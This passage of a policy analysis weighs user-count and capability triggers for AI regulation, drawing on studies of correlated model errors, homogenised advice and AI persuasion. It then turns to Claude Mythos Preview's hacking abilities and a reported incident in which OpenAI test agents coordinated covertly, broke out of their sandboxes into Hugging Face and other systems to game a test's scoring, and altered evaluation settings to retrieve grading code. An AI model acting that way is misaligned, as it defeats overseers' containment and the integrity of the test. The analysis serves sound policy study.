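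If OpenAI's duties had depended on the total number of ChatGPT users, they would have covered these people until GPT-4o's last day in ChatGPT, but not if they used it elsewhere afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retired models remained available through the API, so anyone with some technical skill could keep talking to GPT-4o in an app that may have had only a handful of users.

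## Experiments on uniform and slanted advice

GPT-4o's flattery varied from person to person because the model agreed with whatever each user already thought. A popular model can also do harm by giving everyone the same advice, even if that advice is usually good.

### One adviser for a million people

Suppose a million people ask the same question, and advisers get it wrong 2 per cent of the time. If each person has an independent adviser, about 20,000 people get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 140. If everyone shares one adviser, there is a 98 per cent chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 2 per cent chance that all million do. The average is still 20,000, but the standard deviation is 140,000, a thousand times larger.

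The larger spread matters little if each mistake harms only the person who makes it. If a wrong answer about a recipe wastes $10 of food, the average loss is $200,000 with either kind of adviser, and losses above and below that average even out over many recipes.

Whether people share an adviser matters a lot if the harm jumps once enough of them make the same mistake. Suppose people ask whether a bank is safe, and the bank can repay 50,000 depositors in a week. With independent advisers, about 20,000 people withdraw their money for no reason and the bank survives. With a shared adviser, there is a 2 per cent chance that a million people try to withdraw and the bank fails.

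Shortages work similarly, although sharing an adviser can also make them rarer. If pharmacies have 15,000 spare packs of a medicine and separate advisers lead 20,000 people to each buy one by mistake, there will always be a shortage. A shared adviser would cause a shortage only 2 per cent of the time, but that shortage would be much worse.

People who share an adviser also lose a way of noticing mistakes. Suppose three friends each follow an adviser who is wrong 2 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their advisers make mistakes independently and the friends go with the majority, they will be wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time. If they share one adviser, they will be wrong as often as the adviser is, and none of them will disagree and alert the others to the mistake.

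Real advice falls between these extremes, because people word their questions differently and chatbots vary their answers. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If the errors of N advisers each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of advisers, N, grows, but the second stays the same. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 140 people to 14,000.

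### How a more accurate algorithm can lower welfare

When people compete for the same thing, sharing an adviser can leave them worse off even if the adviser is better than any they had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

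If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking it would often get its own first choice, who might be a good candidate that the algorithm had underrated. These invented figures show the average value of a firm's hire:

| What the firm uses | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 94 | 92 |
| The algorithm | 97 | 92.5 |

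Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 92.5 each. They would each get 94 if the algorithm didn't exist.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of staff accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect, provided that two conditions hold:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in a ranking is on average better than the second one in the same ranking.
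- A firm that chooses second does better if its rival's ranking is less accurate, because such a rival leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the staff. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own staff, because it benefits from a second opinion. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two.

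At that point, the two hires the firms make with the algorithm have the same total value as two hires made by staff, one choosing first and the other choosing second after a rival with the algorithm. If neither firm used the algorithm, the staff who chose second would face a less accurate rival and, by the second condition, do better, so the total would be higher. With a slightly better algorithm, both firms strictly prefer to use it, yet they are still worse off than if neither did.

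The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, they found a case where the firms lost about 4 per cent. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, sharing it is better for everyone. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

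The theory applies to chatbot users who want the same scarce thing, such as a flat or a job, but not to people asking how long to boil an egg, even if there are a million of them.

### The same people rejected everywhere

A shared system can also concentrate its mistakes on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this in *Picking on the Same Person* by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' mistakes were independent. Suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20 per cent of applicants. If the mistakes were independent, 0.8 per cent of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 4 per cent, the measure is 4 divided by 0.8, or 5.

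The experiments tested whether sharing training data makes systems fail the same people, using standard datasets such as German credit records and US census surveys. Systems trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often than systems trained on separate samples from the same source. The two sets of systems had almost identical error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, the effect was also much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness test comparing groups could miss it.

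The results for shared models were mixed. In tests with photographs, systems built on a common model were less likely to fail the same people than systems the researchers trained from scratch. The systems trained from scratch had all learned from one smaller set of photographs, which may explain why they had the same weaknesses despite being trained separately.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 20 language models. The models scored real CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had each picked a quarter of applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so this figure may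 overstate the unfairness.

The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found jobs then did best if all firms used the same model, because the people it favoured got several offers and could take the one they liked most. Firms found the best candidates when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models were more alike in their mistakes than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

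### How similar different models' answers are

Homogenisation occurs when people's answers, choices or writing become more alike because they rely on the same or similar models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an influential 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received story ideas from an AI produced short stories that readers found more creative but that were also more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a more extreme result from a reanalysis of another experiment. Only 6 per cent of the toy ideas that people developed with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 per cent of those developed without it.

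People could avoid some of this by using different chatbots, if those chatbots gave different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

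In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same request will always look fairly similar, because they share a topic and a format. They found that even when two answers to a request contained different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two or three times as often, so the measurement explains only part of the similarity.

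Neither study collected human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, and it found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They could make answers more varied by changing the prompt. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) also reports that a different prompt could make students' essays more diverse with the same model. Homogenisation therefore depends partly on how a company designs its product, and changing a chatbot's standing instructions is far cheaper than retraining the model.

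### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Two chatbots that give the same wrong dose of a medicine might do damage, unlike two that write similar metaphors. To study such correlated errors, Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

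| | Helm leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts a match 60 per cent of the time for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer adds only about two percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers open models, a shared developer or architecture mattered more and accuracy mattered less.

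The explanation could be fairly harmless. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and a good model is more likely to choose those. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions, in which case the best models would all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with a very different test. They gave seven models 64 trading decisions and removed the part of each model's behaviour that was a sensible response to the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only seven models, the result is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it supports the leaderboard results.

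Stronger models still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two older models are each wrong on 30 questions out of 100 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them. Two newer models are each wrong on 10 and give the same wrong answer on 5. Shared mistakes have fallen from 9 to 5, but when the first model is wrong, the chance that the second repeats its mistake has risen from 30 to 50 per cent. People who check one chatbot's answer with another will be right more often than before, but they will have less reason to rely on the second to catch the first one's mistakes.

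Ross and colleagues then simulated a market to see when agreement between models helps. In most runs, replacing traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. This reversed when every AI trader received the same false commentary each round that the asset was overvalued by 25 to 30 per cent. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary told the models to trade on the false estimate, so the experiment partly tested how easily they could be fooled. Because each market used a single model, we can't tell whether a mixture would have been safer.

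### Advice about money

Financial advice shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of uniformity. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked about 1,000 US adults to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing. They sent the prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated outcomes for people who followed its advice throughout their lives.

Nearly everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Many respondents had saved very little, so becoming more alike in this way would help them. Gemini 3 Flash and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results, so switching between these chatbots would make little difference.

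The advice also had systematic flaws. People who lost their jobs would cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings, and retired people would spend too little. When a prompt mentioned uncertainty about the economy, GPT-5.2 recommended saving more and holding fewer shares. This is reasonable for one household, but if tens of millions of people asked for advice during a market panic, it could persuade many of them to sell at the same time and make the panic worse. The simulation can't show this, because it takes investment returns as given.

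Several financial authorities, including the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund, have warned about herding caused by AI. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), earlier research described the risk from conversational advice to investors without quantifying it.

The danger depends on how much the advice varies between people. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, found that language models based their investment advice largely on clients' stated risk tolerance and little on their other circumstances. Choukhmane and colleagues found more variation. For example, following the answers to men's prompts led to about 5 per cent more wealth at age 60 than following the answers to women's. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from what men and women wrote, and the rest from the effect of the stated gender on the model's advice.

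A chatbot doesn't give all its users the same portfolio. But in a crisis, many people will describe the same worry, so the differences that come from what users write will shrink.

### Whether people follow the advice

Uniform advice can only cause uniform behaviour if people act on it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as forecasting share prices or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, while others decided without one.

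The conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot favoured arguments for whatever the user already leaned towards. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the conversations to push people further apart. The conversations also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer, so people became more alike at least partly because they learned something useful. For decisions that depend on personal preferences, it is harder to tell whether becoming more alike was good for them.

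This is important to weigh against the flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which had no group without a chatbot. However, those experiments measured how people felt about personal conflicts, while these measured choices with money at stake.

Other experiments found little or no effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's moral recommendations had about as much influence as social pressure from people when the AI gave its reasons, and less when it gave none.

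In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether chatbots influence people's values without trying to persuade them. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most participants first talked through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed text compiled from the three models' output.

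All three chatbots shifted people's priorities towards personal goals such as achievement and away from social ones. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale compared with the group that only read the text. It had almost disappeared by the next task, and the advice participants wrote did not become detectably more alike.

Chatbots can therefore shift people's opinions in the same direction without making those opinions more alike. If a million people with varied opinions all move slightly to the left, the average changes but their opinions remain as varied as before. A test of homogenisation would not detect this shift, so a regulator would need to test for slant separately.

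### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments on slanted advice concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models which side to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

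The researchers could then compare different ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
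| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Scale made models more persuasive, but a change in later training had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o, from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5, though Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it took more than five times as much compute to train. On their estimates, GPT-4.5 is above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and GPT-4o is below it, so a law with that threshold would cover GPT-4.5 but not the more persuasive GPT-4o.

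Selecting the best replies also raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9. That matched or exceeded the effect of an older version of GPT-4o, even though training the small model used less than a tenth of the EU's compute threshold.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims did not seem to make it more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

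A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change from talking to GPT-4o remained, which is enough to matter in a close election. If 4 million voters discuss an election with chatbots that lean the same way, and one in 200 changes sides, 20,000 votes move and the margin between two candidates changes by 40,000.

However, these models had instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots usually lack. The evidence about ordinary chatbots is weaker and more mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes to four divisive political issues. But Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Their own opinions then leaned the same way, and most did not notice the influence. A company or government that deliberately slanted a popular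 chatbot could probably change some opinions, but we know much less about the effect of the unintended slants that Röttger and colleagues worry about.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Paid participants have to follow a political conversation that people at home could leave at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that few people may choose to have long, detailed political discussions with a chatbot, which would limit the effect in practice.

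Later experiments came closer to real behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with people, including champion debaters who had researched the topics in advance. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. This supports the idea that AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information quickly.

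In the final experiment, participants could give real money to Save the Children, and the AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues had a very different result, probably because its AI acted as an adviser rather than a fundraiser. A company's instructions to its model may matter more than how convincing people find the model.

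There is also some evidence of homogenisation in everyday use. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis of real GPT conversations that found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after the release of some new versions, though diversity increased in other periods. The timing of the drops is consistent with the model being responsible, since millions of people switch models at once, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage them to do different things.

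### What this means for triggers

A law that counts each model's users separately can miss mistakes that many models share. Suppose ten companies each have a model with 2.5 million users in the EU, and a reach trigger applies at 3 million. If all ten models give the same wrong advice about a medicine, up to 25 million people could receive it, yet none of the models meets the trigger. A trigger of 2 million would cover all ten, but each developer would test only its own model and wouldn't know that the other models made the same mistake.

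Somebody therefore needs to compare the models. A regulator could put the same thousand questions to every popular chatbot each month and look for wrong answers they share. It could then add up the users of all the models that make each mistake and deal with the most widespread mistakes first. This would require little work from companies. Much of the data already exists, and Kim and colleagues want the organisations that run leaderboards to track correlations between models continuously.

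It is harder to decide what developers should have to do about the results. No single company causes the overlap, and requiring models to differ would be dangerous where only one answer is right. A developer could have a duty to correct a shared factual mistake once someone finds it. For open questions, such as which career to choose, a regulator could ask developers to have their chatbots present several options by default. The experiments with prompts suggest that this would take little effort.

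Capability also changes how much harm a given number of users can lead to. Return to the million people with one question, and suppose that better models make fewer mistakes but more similar ones. The correlations here are invented:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an answer is wrong | 2% | 1% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average number of people with a wrong answer | 20,000 | 10,000 |
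| Standard deviation | 44,000 | 70,000 |

The newer models give a wrong answer to half as many people on average, but the spread around that average is about 60 per cent larger. This is an improvement for recipes but could be worse for bank runs, because a very large number of people are more likely to make the same mistake at once.

A regulator who treated capability and reach as separate causes of harm would overlook how they combine. User numbers help estimate how many people a mistake could affect, but estimating how likely those people are to make it together requires comparing models. So far, the evidence that stronger models' mistakes overlap more comes from multiple-choice questions and trading decisions. Before using it to set a trigger for safety obligations, a regulator should check whether the same is true when people ask about health, money and work.

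## Powerful models with few or no users: Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

Shared mistakes become dangerous when many people rely on the models that make them, but two cases from 2026 involved very capable models with few or no users. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about fifty organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

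### What Mythos Preview could do

A software flaw can go unnoticed for decades because few people have the skill to find it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release on 7 April, reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

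Anthropic picked these examples from its model's successes, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

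The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Who had access

The developer with thirty client organisations is therefore plausible. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

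Even with all 200 organisations, no user threshold comes close to applying. The EU AI Act's presumption about business users starts at 10,000, fifty times as many. Röttger and colleagues would count each organisation as one API customer, and their trigger would probably be in the millions. Even if every organisation gave the model to 500 employees and the regulator counted them all, the total would be only 100,000. A threshold low enough to cover fifty customers would also cover nearly every AI product on sale.

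The number of users would also be a poor measure of how many people the model could harm. Anthropic estimates that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Most of those people will never use Mythos Preview, but they are exposed because their bank, hospital or phone company runs software that somebody could attack with it.

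A capability threshold for hacking would have applied, but Anthropic had no such rule requiring it to withhold the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, notes that the decision to withhold it did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The card's conclusions under that policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking by users. The most important precaution in this case was therefore voluntary, and a competitor with the same model could have released it to everybody. A legal threshold would make such precautions depend less on one company's judgement, though most existing laws would only require the company to assess and reduce the risk, not to withhold the model.

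The card describes tests of political bias and user wellbeing as less relevant because so few people would use the model, and puts them in an appendix. This is sensible because flattery like GPT-4o's would do little damage among fifty security teams.

### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But most companies don't publish how many flaws they repair in their own products.

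Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of what its models have found there. It covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models together, and these were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
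| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or about one in seven, and Anthropic expected many more patches because most of the reports were recent.

The security company VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), explains that the 217 are flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software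 flaws, which may explain its sharp tone.

VulnCheck is still right that flaws have been found far faster than they have been fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's models found another 11,813 possible flaws, while the ledger recorded only 15 more fixes. There are too few people to fix them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

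Maintainers also have to read reports that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without an outside check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

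Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Giving an ordinary model to many people who can fix the flaws it finds may therefore improve security faster than giving a better one to a few experts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

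OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, an academic test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment that should have isolated it from the other agents and the outside world. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on what went wrong. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

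Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages.

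The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the investigation, they found within four hours a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

The recorded damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents got into a small set of Hugging Face's code repositories and obtained permission to change them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other companies' systems, including that of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. Nobody appears to have suffered physical harm. But developers around the world download models and code from Hugging Face, so an attacker who secretly altered them might do a great deal of harm.

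The agents had no users. A rule triggered by ChatGPT's user numbers would have covered OpenAI, but its duties would have concerned ChatGPT. Assessing how a chatbot describes election candidates, for example, would not have led anyone to inspect the sandboxes used in a hacking test.

A capability trigger would have fitted better, because OpenAI was running the test to measure a dangerous ability. But a law that only required more capability tests could have made such an accident more likely, since the danger came from the test itself. The law would also need to require developers to contain the tests and stop them when something goes wrong.

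Axios reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, ten days before the start of what OpenAI defines as the incident. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Laws that define an incident by its harm would not require a company to report such an alert, because no harm has occurred yet. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses so that they can find hazards before they cause harm.

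Another incident occurred on 19 July, when five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Like the suits over GPT-4o, this lawsuit came only after the harm.

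### Which laws apply before release

Companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The model's system card says that Anthropic, for the first time, arranged a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The card also reports that early internal versions took a few problematic actions and that Anthropic later found faults in its safety processes.

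Few laws cover this stage. California's SB 53 does, by requiring developers to assess risks from internal use. That requirement would apply to Mythos Preview if the compute used to train it exceeded the law's threshold, which is likely, though the amount is not public. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

The EU AI Act mostly applies only after a company puts a model on the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97 also leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether this exempts a model that helps engineers write the code for a commercial chatbot.

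The Act does give the Commission some early warning. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider may learn this during training. The exemption for development ends once a company supplies a model commercially in the EU, even to only fifty customers. Anthropic seems to have prepared for these rules. Its system card names an Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose models in Europe, and outside groups tested Mythos Preview for risks including the four that the EU's Code of Practice specifies. A compute threshold can therefore lead to tests of a model that hardly anyone can use.

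It is less clear how the Act applies to the break-in. The exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory. OpenAI planned a laboratory test, and the agents reached real systems without permission. An amendment could settle this by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects anyone outside the company.

Under ordinary law, victims can still sue for negligence, and computer crime statutes prohibit unauthorised access whatever the company's size. But those statutes usually require intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anybody. SB 53 and the companies' own policies are therefore the main constraints on internal use.

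### How long access stayed limited

Restricting a model does not stop competitors from building one like it. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model that was also meant for a small set of companies. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

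One arrived sooner, as the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3 as an open model by mid-September, a little over five months after Anthropic's announcement. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

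Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has argued for restricting such models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.3 and judged it the most capable open model for cyber tasks, though that ranking doesn't establish that it is equal to Mythos Preview.

AISI's measurements give a more careful estimate of the delay. In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2, the best open model it had tested, with earlier closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

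A delay of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because the best models improve quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an open model five months behind can complete tasks only about half as long as the best closed model can. This gap does little to protect an organisation whose defences have not improved since April, because attackers need only a model good enough to get past those defences.

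Since 6 October, Anthropic has also let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Models this good at hacking were therefore limited to a few dozen or a few hundred organisations for about half a year.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes a 24 November statement by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 but does not show that it caused the rise, since attackers could also choose from many older models. Resold access also makes user counts less reliable, because a developer may record one paying customer when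 dozens of criminals share the account.

These dates are strong evidence against relying on user numbers to regulate this kind of harm. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties will apply to ChatGPT more than fourteen months after OpenAI first declared enough users to qualify. A model similar to Mythos Preview became free to download in little more than five months. A duty triggered by large numbers of users would have begun after the ability had spread, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Duties that apply during training and testing may be the only ones that come in time: protecting the weights from theft, testing the safeguards before release, and warning the people who maintain vulnerable software.

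But such duties must cover more than the leading company, because Anthropic's caution placed no obligation on Zhipu. A threshold set relative to the best current models could cover both companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a one-year limit, and the best open models are well within it on AISI's figures. Enforcing the duty against a foreign developer that gives its model away would still be difficult.

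### The case against relying on capability

Neither case produced a disaster. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. The National Cyber Security Centre considered the recent attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The victims were few compared with the number of people in crisis who were talking to GPT-4o.

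But the low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was harmless. Anthropic kept the model away from most attackers and told maintainers about flaws before publishing them, so we would expect few attacks even if the model was very dangerous. Like the figures on ChatGPT users in distress, the number doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. The months since September are more informative because attackers have had a capable open model. So far, nobody has reported a catastrophe.

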